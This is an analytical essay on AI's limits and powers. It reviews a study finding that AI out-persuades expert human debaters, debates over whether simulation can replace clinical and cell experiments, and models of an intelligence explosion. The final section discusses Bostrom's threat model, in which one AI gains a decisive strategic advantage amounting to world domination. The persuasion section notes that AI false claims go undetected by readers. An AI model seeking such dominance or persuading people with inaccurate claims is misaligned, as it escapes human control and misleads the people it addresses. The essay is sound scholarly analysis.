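### Can AI outpersuade trained persuaders?

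Machines have a clear lead in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a persuader. The platform randomly assigned them a person or an AI, without telling them which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. To give the human persuaders the best chance, the researchers offered prizes of up to 1,000 pounds, let the debaters choose the proposals, and paid them to prepare.

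| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

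Much of the AI's lead came from how much it could write in the time available. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points.

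This is the most direct evidence here that speed can increase influence, but the researchers restricted length and speed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It also suggests that human reading speed limits the advantage of writing faster. At a typical 240 words per minute, a person needs about 74 seconds to read 294 words, so an AI that wrote them a million times faster would still have to wait that long for a reply.

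The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. The AI seems to have persuaded people mainly by giving them more to consider, but the data don't show whether the number of claims impressed people or whether each person was more likely to meet an argument that suited them.

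The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a one-pound bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change many later decisions, but it can change one that a person makes immediately.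 The experiments didn't test the effect of repeated conversations.

The general conjecture that AI would not greatly outperform trained persuaders now looks wrong for text conversations between strangers. The AI's effect on opinions was over 50% larger than even that of elite debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower claim, about persuading people to act against their own interests, remains largely untested. The donors gave up at most a pound, for a cause that many of them probably approved of. Someone asked to hand over their savings, or an official asked to give a system more access, has much stronger reasons to resist. The results also may not apply to face-to-face conversations or to persuaders whom people already know and trust.

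More information did not necessarily help participants judge what they read. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to people feeling they had learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend more on the people who build and deploy it than on its audience.

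## Can simulation replace experiments in the real world?

A persuasive AI has to wait for people to read what it writes. Similarly, a fast machine working in medicine has to wait for cells to grow and for patients to get better or worse. Kurzweil expects that computers will simulate cells and patients accurately enough to make this second wait unnecessary.

### Kurzweil's simulated trials

In a *Wired* column, *AI-powered bio-tech can help deploy a vaccine in record time*, Kurzweil (2020) predicted that by the end of the decade people would model all of biology and test treatments "without the need for human trials". He imagined computers taking hours or days to test trillions of possible drugs on tens of thousands of simulated patients over years of simulated time.

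Kurzweil is more cautious in his 2024 book. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how* (2024), an extract in *Fortune*, he writes that by the end of the 2020s simulators will produce "some key safety and efficacy data" in hours instead of years. He still expects simulated trials to replace human ones, but he sets no deadline for that.

He explains the attraction in another extract, *How AI Supercharges Drug Research*. A new drug typically takes a decade to reach the market and costs $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion. Only 13.8 percent of the candidates that enter human trials win approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator.

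Kurzweil's plan for simulating a patient starts with proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. In 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaFold accurately predicted the shapes of 25 out of 43 test proteins, while the runner-up predicted three. Kurzweil says its successor is nearly as accurate as laboratory methods for almost any protein. He expects AI to simulate groups of proteins next, then the working parts of cells, whole cells, tissues, organs and finally the body. In an essay for *The Economist*, quoted at length by the economics website Econlib, he concedes that the larger simulations will need much more laboratory research, but calls the roadmap clear.

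Kurzweil says two opposing forces will govern the shift to simulated trials. People will rightly worry that a simulation could miss something and pass a dangerous drug as safe. But a simulated trial can include far more patients than a real one, with combinations of illnesses and backgrounds that no real trial could cover, and faster approval may save lives. He also expects bureaucratic resistance, but thinks the technology will prevail because it works.

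However, simulating many patients does little to address the worry about safety, because they all come from the same model. If the model leaves out a side effect, no simulated patient will have it.

### What a simulation needs

Suppose a patient takes a pill every eight hours, and the body removes half of the drug present every four hours. Some of each dose remains when the next one arrives, so the drug builds up until the body removes as much between pills as each pill adds. If *t* is the time between pills and *h* is the time the body takes to remove half, the highest level, measured in doses, is

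1 / (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*))

which here comes to 1.33. In a patient with failing kidneys, *h* might be 24 hours. The drug would then build up to 4.8 doses, which could be poisonous.

The formula is correct only for drugs that the body removes in proportion to the amount present. It fails for alcohol, because the liver soon reaches its limit and then removes a roughly constant amount per hour. Even where the formula holds, researchers have to measure *h*, with separate measurements for people with bad kidneys. They then have to take blood samples from patients to check the predicted levels.

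If a programmer enters a drug half-life of four hours for everyone, a million simulated patients who take a dose every eight hours will all peak at 1.33 doses in the body. Half-lives vary between real patients, so this result will be wrong for some of them, and a faster computer would only produce the same error sooner.

Speed helps a great deal when the model is good enough and there are many cases to try. Kurzweil's best example is an antibiotic search at MIT in 2020, in which a program assessed 107 million compounds in a matter of hours and picked out 23. The program had learned which kinds of molecule stop bacteria growing from laboratory tests of about 2,300 other compounds, not by simulating a bacterium. It spared the researchers more than a hundred million tests, but they still had to test the 23 in the laboratory to find the eight that worked.

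### Kelly on "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attacked the idea that intelligence alone can solve such problems in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He imagined a machine smarter than people appearing on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much". He argued that nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He added that experiments on living things take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks.

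Kelly (2017) argued that a simulation can run faster than the thing it represents only because it leaves something out. A model of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. Researchers also have to test the simplified model against real bodies, and those tests can go only as fast as the bodies do. Kelly accepted that simulations speed up science by helping people discard unpromising ideas.

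A simulation can often leave things out without harm. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring almost everything about the Sun, Earth and Moon except their positions, motions, sizes and masses. They know they can ignore the rest because they have long checked such predictions against the sky.

Biologists seldom know in advance what they can ignore. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. The cause was a chemical seeping from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. A simulation of the reaction would have left out the gasket, because until then nobody had a reason to include it.

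But Kelly underestimated how much a machine could learn from existing data. In 2008 he mocked a story in which a superhuman AI solves the problem of protein folding in a few hours. Thirteen years later DeepMind released a program that could predict the shape of a typical protein within hours, where a laboratory might have needed months or years. The program replaced a great many experiments, but it had learned from the structures that laboratories had worked out over the previous half-century, about 180,000 of which were available to biologists by then.

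### Fewer and better experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a blogger's reply to Kelly, argues that a better mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one needs a thousand to discover. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone built a microscope, so they don't always make good use of what they have. The blogger also describes a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of only six by seven pixels. But they needed so little new information because they had seen his portrait before, and researchers studying an unknown disease lack that kind of prior knowledge.

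The claim about ten experiments can be exactly right, as an invented case shows. Suppose one compound in a collection of 1,000 kills a parasite, and each test takes three months. Testing the compounds one after another could take 250 years. A clever researcher numbers them from 0 to 999 and writes each number as ten binary digits. She prepares ten mixtures. The first contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If only the first, third and tenth mixtures kill the parasite, the compound's number is 1010000001 in binary, or 641.

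Ten tests have replaced a thousand, and because she can run them all at once, she has the answer in three months. She can't get it sooner, however clever she is. The method also assumes that exactly one compound works, that the others don't interfere with it and that no test gives a false result. If these assumptions are wrong, she needs another round of tests.

### When thinking takes 90 percent of the time

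Amdahl's rule, which an earlier section used for computer processors, also applies to a research project. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which nine go on thinking and one on experiments that must wait for the thinking. If the thinking becomes a million times faster, the nine years shrink to less than five minutes, but the experiments still take a year. The project becomes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000,000) ≈ 10

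times faster. Thinking only a hundred times faster would already have made it 9.2 times faster, so nearly all of the remaining speed is wasted. To do better than ten, the researchers have to shorten the experiments. If better planning halves them, the project becomes 20 times faster.

In some real projects, thinking takes much less than 90 percent of the time. Kurzweil praises how quickly the American company Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine, two days after Chinese authorities released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days later. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days after the sequence came out, and trials and manufacturing took most of that time. If Moderna had designed the vaccine instantly, it would have saved two days, or 0.6 percent of the total.

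### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of 2024, takes a position between Kurzweil and Kelly. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He asks how much a project would gain from more intelligence when it also needs other things. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that can hold an intelligent machine back:

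- Cells, animals, people and machinery work at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts.
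- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects intelligence to eventually find ways around some of these limits, for instance by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on animals. He guesses that AI could make biology progress about ten times faster, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts it could fit 100 years into one, because too many experiments would have to succeed on the first attempt.

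His main reason for optimism is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and scientists could often have made them earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system now used to edit genes. He says biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see this use. But they needed part of that time for experiments, which did not show that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. Better thinking might therefore have saved many of the 25 years, but probably not all.

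Amodei also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The arithmetic supports him. To compare recovery rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, a trial that meets the usual statistical standards needs roughly

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients in each group. If a drug raises recovery from 50 to 55 percent, that is about 1,560 patients per group. If it raises recovery from 50 to 90 percent, 17 are enough. An AI that designed much better drugs would therefore shorten trials without simulating anybody.

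This helps less with safety. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such death, however well the drug works. If a harm takes five years to appear, the trial has to run for at least five years to detect it. A simulator could shorten safety testing only if it already included the cause of the harm.

McCarty, who edits a biology magazine, replied to Amodei that an accurate simulated cell "is not possible by computation alone". Even the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists have studied more than any other microbe, has hundreds of genes whose purpose nobody knows. Biologists who put a plant gene into *E. coli* usually have to run the experiment to find out whether the gene will make a working protein. McCarty therefore wants faster experiments and better measurements, which would also supply the data for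 better simulations. He points out that inserting new DNA into cells, a step in most molecular biology, takes up to a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day.

### Can a model predict how a cell responds?

The cell is the third or fourth step on Kurzweil's route, and researchers have directly tested how well models simulate it. They turn a gene's activity up or down in living cells, measure how active thousands of other genes become, and compare the results with a model's predictions. Drugs also change gene activity, so a model that failed this test would be a poor basis for a simulated patient.

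Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven AI models. Five were foundation models, which learn general patterns from large collections of cells before researchers adapt them to a task. The data came from human leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of increasing the activity of the other 62 pairs.

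Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mainly compared the seven models with simple addition. If activating one gene raises the activity of a third gene by 2 units on a logarithmic scale, and activating another raises it by 3, addition predicts that activating both will raise it by 5. All seven models made substantially larger errors than addition did. Addition can't predict surprising joint effects of two genes, and the researchers found 5,035 of those among 124,000 measurements. But no model was better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change.

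The developers of three of the models had also claimed that their models could predict the effect of switching genes that were not switched in the training data. In a test of two of these models, neither consistently beat a rule that predicts the average of all the changes in the training data. A simple linear model trained on similar experiments on another type of cell made the best predictions. This supports McCarty's view that the field is short of the right experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines that they describe as cancerous, so their results may not hold for other cells.

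*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, also reports a simple method that beats the best deep learning models. *Systema* compared three established models with simple averages on ten datasets and found that the models and the averages performed about equally well.

The largest public test was a competition run by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the institute measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after silencing 300 genes, and more than 300 teams submitted final predictions. The models did not consistently beat simple baselines on every measure, though they improved at telling the effects of different genes apart and at finding which genes changed. Almost all had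 a larger average error than a prediction of the average cell. The winning team added ordinary statistics to its AI because AI alone was not reliably better. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how the company came 15th with a type of model that dates from 1970.

How badly the AI models are doing depends on what people want to use them for. In this invented example, three drugs change a gene's activity by different amounts.

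| Drug | Measured change | Predicted by the average | Predicted by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| Average error | | 1.3 | 5 |

The average has a much smaller error than the model, but it doesn't show which drug is strongest. The model ranks the drugs correctly but gets the size of every effect wrong. A laboratory that can afford to test only one drug should use the model to choose it, but a doctor who needs to know the right dose should use neither.

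*VCBench* (2026) notes that measures of each gene's specific effect can reveal advantages of deep learning that overall error does not show. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the matter undecided and recommends choosing the measure to suit the use. The models may already help biologists choose experiments, but the evidence that they can replace experiments is weak.

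The 2026 competition is harder because models have to predict the effects of silencing genes in six types of cell without any data on how those cells respond to such changes. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that the task was chosen because biologists most need predictions for cells they can't easily experiment on. The organisers plan to announce the winners in the second half of November, and would be "pleasantly surprised" if anyone could reliably replace the experiment this year.

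### AI-designed drugs in human trials

Doctors have already given patients drugs that AI helped to design. In 2024 a team led by Madura Jayatunga of the Boston Consulting Group counted how many drugs discovered with AI had succeeded in trials. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 out of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work in patients, four out of ten succeeded, which is about normal. Ten drugs are too few to be sure of the phase 2 rate, but the pattern is plausible. Chemists know a good deal about which molecules are likely to be toxic or break down too quickly, and a program can learn this from them, but often nobody knows whether blocking a certain protein will relieve a disease.

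AI helped Insilico Medicine choose both the target protein and the molecule for rentosertib, a promising drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres after 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. The highest-dose group had only 18 people, so a larger trial has to confirm the result. AI shortened the search for the drug, but testing it still required patients to take it for 12 weeks.

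Simulation also contributed to zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with software that calculates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. Its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, the large trials that normally precede approval. The software modeled the interaction between two molecules, which is near the bottom of Kurzweil's route, and the evidence about everything above that came from real patients.

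### Who approves a drug when the evidence is simulated?

Regulators already accept some simulated evidence. In 2008 the FDA agreed that developers of automatic insulin pumps could test their software on 300 simulated people with diabetes instead of on animals. Developers still had to test the pumps on people afterwards. The simulator's equations described how sugar and insulin move through the body, using values measured in real people, but did not model individual cells. A whole-body simulation can therefore be useful long before anyone can simulate a cell, if the question is narrow.

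The FDA also accepts simulations in place of some human studies of how one drug changes the level of another in the blood. These simulations are much like the pill calculation above but include more organs.

Since December 2022, American law has explicitly allowed companies to use computer models, among other methods, in place of animal tests before they try a drug on people. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would phase out animal tests, starting with antibody drugs, and that it wanted to make such tests the exception within three to five years. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI, the FDA tells companies to state what question a model answers, how much the decision depends on it and how serious a wrong decision would be. Companies need more proof that a model is reliable when more depends on it.

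None of this replaces human trials. To approve a drug as effective, the FDA needs evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", which means studies in people. For threats such as anthrax, where deliberately exposing volunteers would be unethical, it accepts animal evidence that a drug works but still requires safety data from people.

Econlib's reviewer thinks that Kurzweil overlooks this power and that simulated trials will replace real ones only if the FDA "backs off in a substantial way". A reader of the review, who says he has been a doctor for a long time, doubts that the FDA is the only obstacle. He says that without the later trials he wouldn't know what dose to prescribe or whether the drug was better than existing ones, and the manufacturer would have little defence if patients sued. He also says the FDA takes about ten months to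 review an ordinary application and six for a priority one. A simulator that produced all the data in an afternoon would not shorten that review unless officials trusted it enough to check less.

It would be reasonable to trust a simulator that had correctly predicted the results of many real trials before anyone knew them. It would also have to beat a simple baseline, as the cell models do. Nearly nine in ten drugs fail in trials, so a program that always predicted failure would be useless even though it would be right almost nine times in ten.

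The FDA could then let simulations replace more of the evidence from human trials while its officials still signed every approval. But if it stopped requiring human trials altogether, it would lose the results that show when a simulator is wrong. Its officials would still have the legal authority to reject a drug, with less and less independent evidence for doing so, especially if the company selling the drug also supplied the simulator. To keep a real choice, they would have to continue requiring human trials for some drugs that had already passed in simulation.

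## Could a speed advantage let one AI system outrun all rivals?

Bostrom's takeover argument begins with one AI system becoming superintelligent while its rivals are well behind. He expects this gap to come from Good's "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which each AI helps build a better one, which then does the research faster. A company that entered this loop slightly ahead of its competitors might come out far ahead, perhaps with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination.

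Not every feedback loop has such dramatic results. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, and no chip company has come to dominate the world. A small lead can grow beyond rivals' reach only if each round of improvement takes less time than the one before, and this continues for many rounds.

### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Yudkowsky described an extreme form of the loop in 1996. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes it as the most compelling argument for a singularity. Suppose human engineers need two years to double the speed of computers, and AIs that are just as capable then take over the work. Their first doubling also takes two years. After that they think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total is

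2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

and infinitely many doublings fit into it. After 20 doublings the AIs would be about a million times faster than at the start, and all the remaining doublings would take place in the last two minutes.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on four assumptions:

- Each doubling takes the same amount of research, however many doublings came before.
- All of the work speeds up with the computers, including any building and testing.
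- The AIs can move to each new computer as soon as they have designed it.
- Computers can become faster without limit.

Suppose making and installing chips takes three months of each doubling, and this time never gets shorter. The doublings speed up at first but soon take about three months each. The first 20 take about eight and a half years, and an infinite number can no longer happen in a finite time. Growth would still be extremely fast by present standards, but a rival three months behind would be only one doubling behind.

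Physics rules out infinite computing speed. A chip that runs at 2 billion cycles per second today would run at about 2 million billion after 20 doublings. Light travels only 0.14 micrometres in one such cycle, not much more than the width of a virus, so two parts of the chip could exchange a signal within a cycle only if they were closer together than that. Hutter accepts that physical laws will probably prevent a true infinity, but he argues that today's computers are so far from those limits that machines could change the world beyond recognition before reaching them.

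Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns doesn't need an infinity either, because it requires only exponential growth. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, explains that by "singularity" he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not a point where anything becomes infinite. Walsh makes the same distinction mathematically. The function 1/(1 − *t*) becomes infinite at *t* = 1, which mathematicians call hyperbolic growth, while 2^*t* grows exponentially and stays finite.

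### Optimization power and recalcitrance

In his 2014 book Bostrom gives a more general formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to make the system one unit more intelligent. If researchers put in 100 units of effort a year and each unit of improvement takes 20, the system gains five units a year.

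The feedback comes from optimization power, the top of the fraction, because a more intelligent system can put more effort into improving itself. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes optimization power as α*I* + β, where *I* is the system's intelligence, α*I* is its own effort and β is everyone else's. If α is 1 and β is 10, a system with an intelligence of 1 does one-eleventh of the work. At 10 it does half, and at 100 it does about 91 percent. Bostrom calls the point where the system begins to do most of the work the "crossover".

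What happens after the crossover depends on recalcitrance. In the table, a system does all the work itself. Its intelligence starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of one unit per year.

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays constant | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| rises in proportion to intelligence | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| rises with the square of intelligence | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

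In the middle row, the system becomes eleven times as intelligent and puts in eleven times as much effort, but each further unit also takes eleven times as much effort, so it never improves by more than one unit a year. If recalcitrance were instead inversely proportional to intelligence, intelligence would become infinite after one year. Yudkowsky's speed explosion is an example of this last case. He assumes that every doubling takes the same work, so the faster the computers already are, the less work it takes to add one more unit of speed.

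Benthall complains that Bostrom provides no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. Walsh points out that the choice of unit affects the result, because exponential growth becomes a straight line if one counts doublings. Two people could therefore watch the same machine improve and disagree about whether its intelligence was exploding. They could still agree on how long the machine and its rivals took to finish a particular job, which is what matters in a race.

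Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low when an AI reaches human level. The AI could quickly read everything on the internet, its owners could buy it more hardware, or one missing insight might suddenly make all the other parts work. But each can happen only once, and AI companies began using the first two before AI reached human level. Language models learned from much of the public internet and ran on enormous computers well before they could do research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress.

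### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that recalcitrance rises. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". *Existential risk from AI* reproduces extracts in which they say that nobody could write the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of human thought, and that the brake would keep neuroscientists from gaining that understanding on Kurzweil's schedule.

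Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed, because the genome contains the instructions for building it. He estimated that the whole genome could be compressed to about 50 million bytes. But short instructions can be very hard to understand. The genome of the bacterium *E. coli* would fit into little more than one million bytes, and biologists have had the complete sequence since 1997, yet hundreds of its genes are still unexplained.

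AI developers have since made much of this dispute irrelevant. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Language model developers took the third route and made a lot of progress without a theory of human thought. Allen and Greaves correctly predicted that neuroscience would be slow, but if they thought progress in AI depended on it, they were mistaken.

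A complexity brake could still slow AI research. Kurzweil's general answer is that the researchers will speed up too. In a passage that *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes, he concedes that unenhanced people will eventually be unable to think fast enough to keep progress accelerating. He then asks what 1,000 scientists could do if each were 1,000 times more intelligent and worked 1,000 times faster. The reviewer expects a future broadly like Kurzweil's but accuses him of picking technologies that fit his law. Readers of the review name some that don't fit, including processor clock speed and aircraft speed, where the record then dated from 1976.

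Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, cite a related criticism by Theodore Modis, who argued that Kurzweil's data fit a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, better than an exponential one. On his curve, growth in complexity should have peaked around 1990. But the two curves look almost the same until the logistic one starts to bend, so a forecaster with only the early data can't tell them apart.

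### Does each doubling take twice the work?

Walsh's best-known objection is that each improvement could be half as large as the last, so that the total never passes a limit. Another objection, which he considers among the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. People find it much easier to learn a new task than to become better learners. When Walsh wrote in 2016, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but people had made all the improvements to deep learning itself.

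This is less true in 2026. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. In one early experiment, an automated system generated ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. But Walsh's distinction still matters, because an AI that becomes better at translation or law does not speed up the loop unless it also becomes better at AI research.

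The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack support. He criticises other philosophers, including Bostrom, for defending the idea with too little evidence. *Summary*, a forum post about his paper, lists five reasons for doubt. One is that long periods of accelerating growth are so unusual that predicting one requires very strong evidence. Another is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

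Hutter partly addresses the burden of proof by citing the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, then every 900 years until the Industrial Revolution, and every 15 years since. If Hanson is right, growth has sped up dramatically at least twice. But two cases are a small sample, nobody measured the Stone Age economy, and the economy still took years to double after each jump.

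There is better evidence on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. *The Singularity is not coming* goes further, claiming that scientific progress is only linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

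However, an intelligence explosion would also increase the number of researchers. Suppose AIs do all the research, and doubling the efficiency of their software lets the same computers run twice as many of them. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if it requires less than twice as much work. In the table, the first doubling takes two years, as in Yudkowsky's example, and ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times more efficient.

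| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 1.4 days | 4.0 years |
| 1.44 times as much | 38 days | 6.9 years |
| 1.78 times as much | 8.5 months | 12.6 years |
| 2 times as much | 2 years | 20 years |
| 3 times as much | 77 years | 227 years |

The chip figures look less discouraging from this point of view. An 18-fold increase over some 20 doublings means that each one took about 15 percent more researchers than the last, well below the 100 percent at which progress stops accelerating. Ideas can therefore become steadily harder to find without preventing an explosion, if the number of researchers grows fast enough. (Chip companies also need factories, which don't multiply when software improves.)

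Chan and colleagues make the same comparison using *r*, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If extra researchers don't get in one another's way, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, so progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below. They cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated *r* from past progress in three areas of AI research. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which correspond to 1.78 and 1.44 in the table.

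Chan and colleagues calculate from these estimates that, once AIs do all AI research, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. This is much quicker than the table suggests because AI software already improves faster than one doubling every two years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write that better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about one doubling every nine months.

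The ten-fold figure assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else holds the research back. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates come from limited data and simplified models. The 22 authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who know the work at first hand but also have an interest in how people see it.

### What can a machine improve about itself?

Benthall looks for the limits in prediction, an ability that almost any plan depends on. He treats a predicting machine as a user of Bayes' rule,

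P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. P(H) is the "prior", the probability before seeing the data. Suppose 1 percent of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90 percent of those who have it and 9 percent of those who don't. By the rule, a patient with a positive result has about a 9 percent chance of having the disease.

A machine that did this calculation a million times faster would still get 9 percent. So would one that redesigned its software to do the calculation more accurately, if it was already doing it correctly. A second, independent positive test would raise the figure to about 50 percent, but somebody has to carry out that test. Benthall's list of what a machine could improve follows the same pattern:

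| What the machine could improve | What limits it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | it can't be better than perfect |
| Speed of the calculation | the hardware |
| The prior | only data can show which prior is better |
| The data | no fixed limit, but the machine has to get them from the world |

He concludes that a machine can't become vastly better at prediction by rewriting itself. It would also need more hardware and data, which may become harder to get. He therefore thinks people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

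Benthall is right that these limits exist, but he doesn't show that machines are close to them. Human programmers have made training 700 times more efficient without reaching a limit. In practice, developers can also improve much of what he counts as the prior by trying several designs and keeping the one that learns most from the same examples.

Benthall's argument is strongest against a machine sealed off from the world, but AI companies constantly give their systems new chips and data. Chan and colleagues point out that data on AI research are also unusually quick to collect, since an AI agent can change a program, run it and see whether it has improved. In biology, results often come more slowly and are harder to interpret. A company could therefore run experiments quickly in AI research and still face Benthall's limits in medicine. Benthall says his argument isn't decisive.

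### Do a million researchers need more computers?

According to Chan and colleagues, once AIs have expert ability at today's running costs, the computers one leading AI company already has could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. But AI researchers test most of their ideas by training and running models, and a million of them would have to share the same computers for their experiments.

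How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A standard formula for combining labour *L* and computing power *C* is

research output = (½*C*^*p* + ½*L*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Suppose *L* and *C* both start at 1, and *L* then grows a thousand-fold while *C* stays the same. If *p* is 0.5, the two are substitutes and output rises 266-fold. If *p* is −1, they are complements and output less than doubles, no matter how many researchers the company adds.

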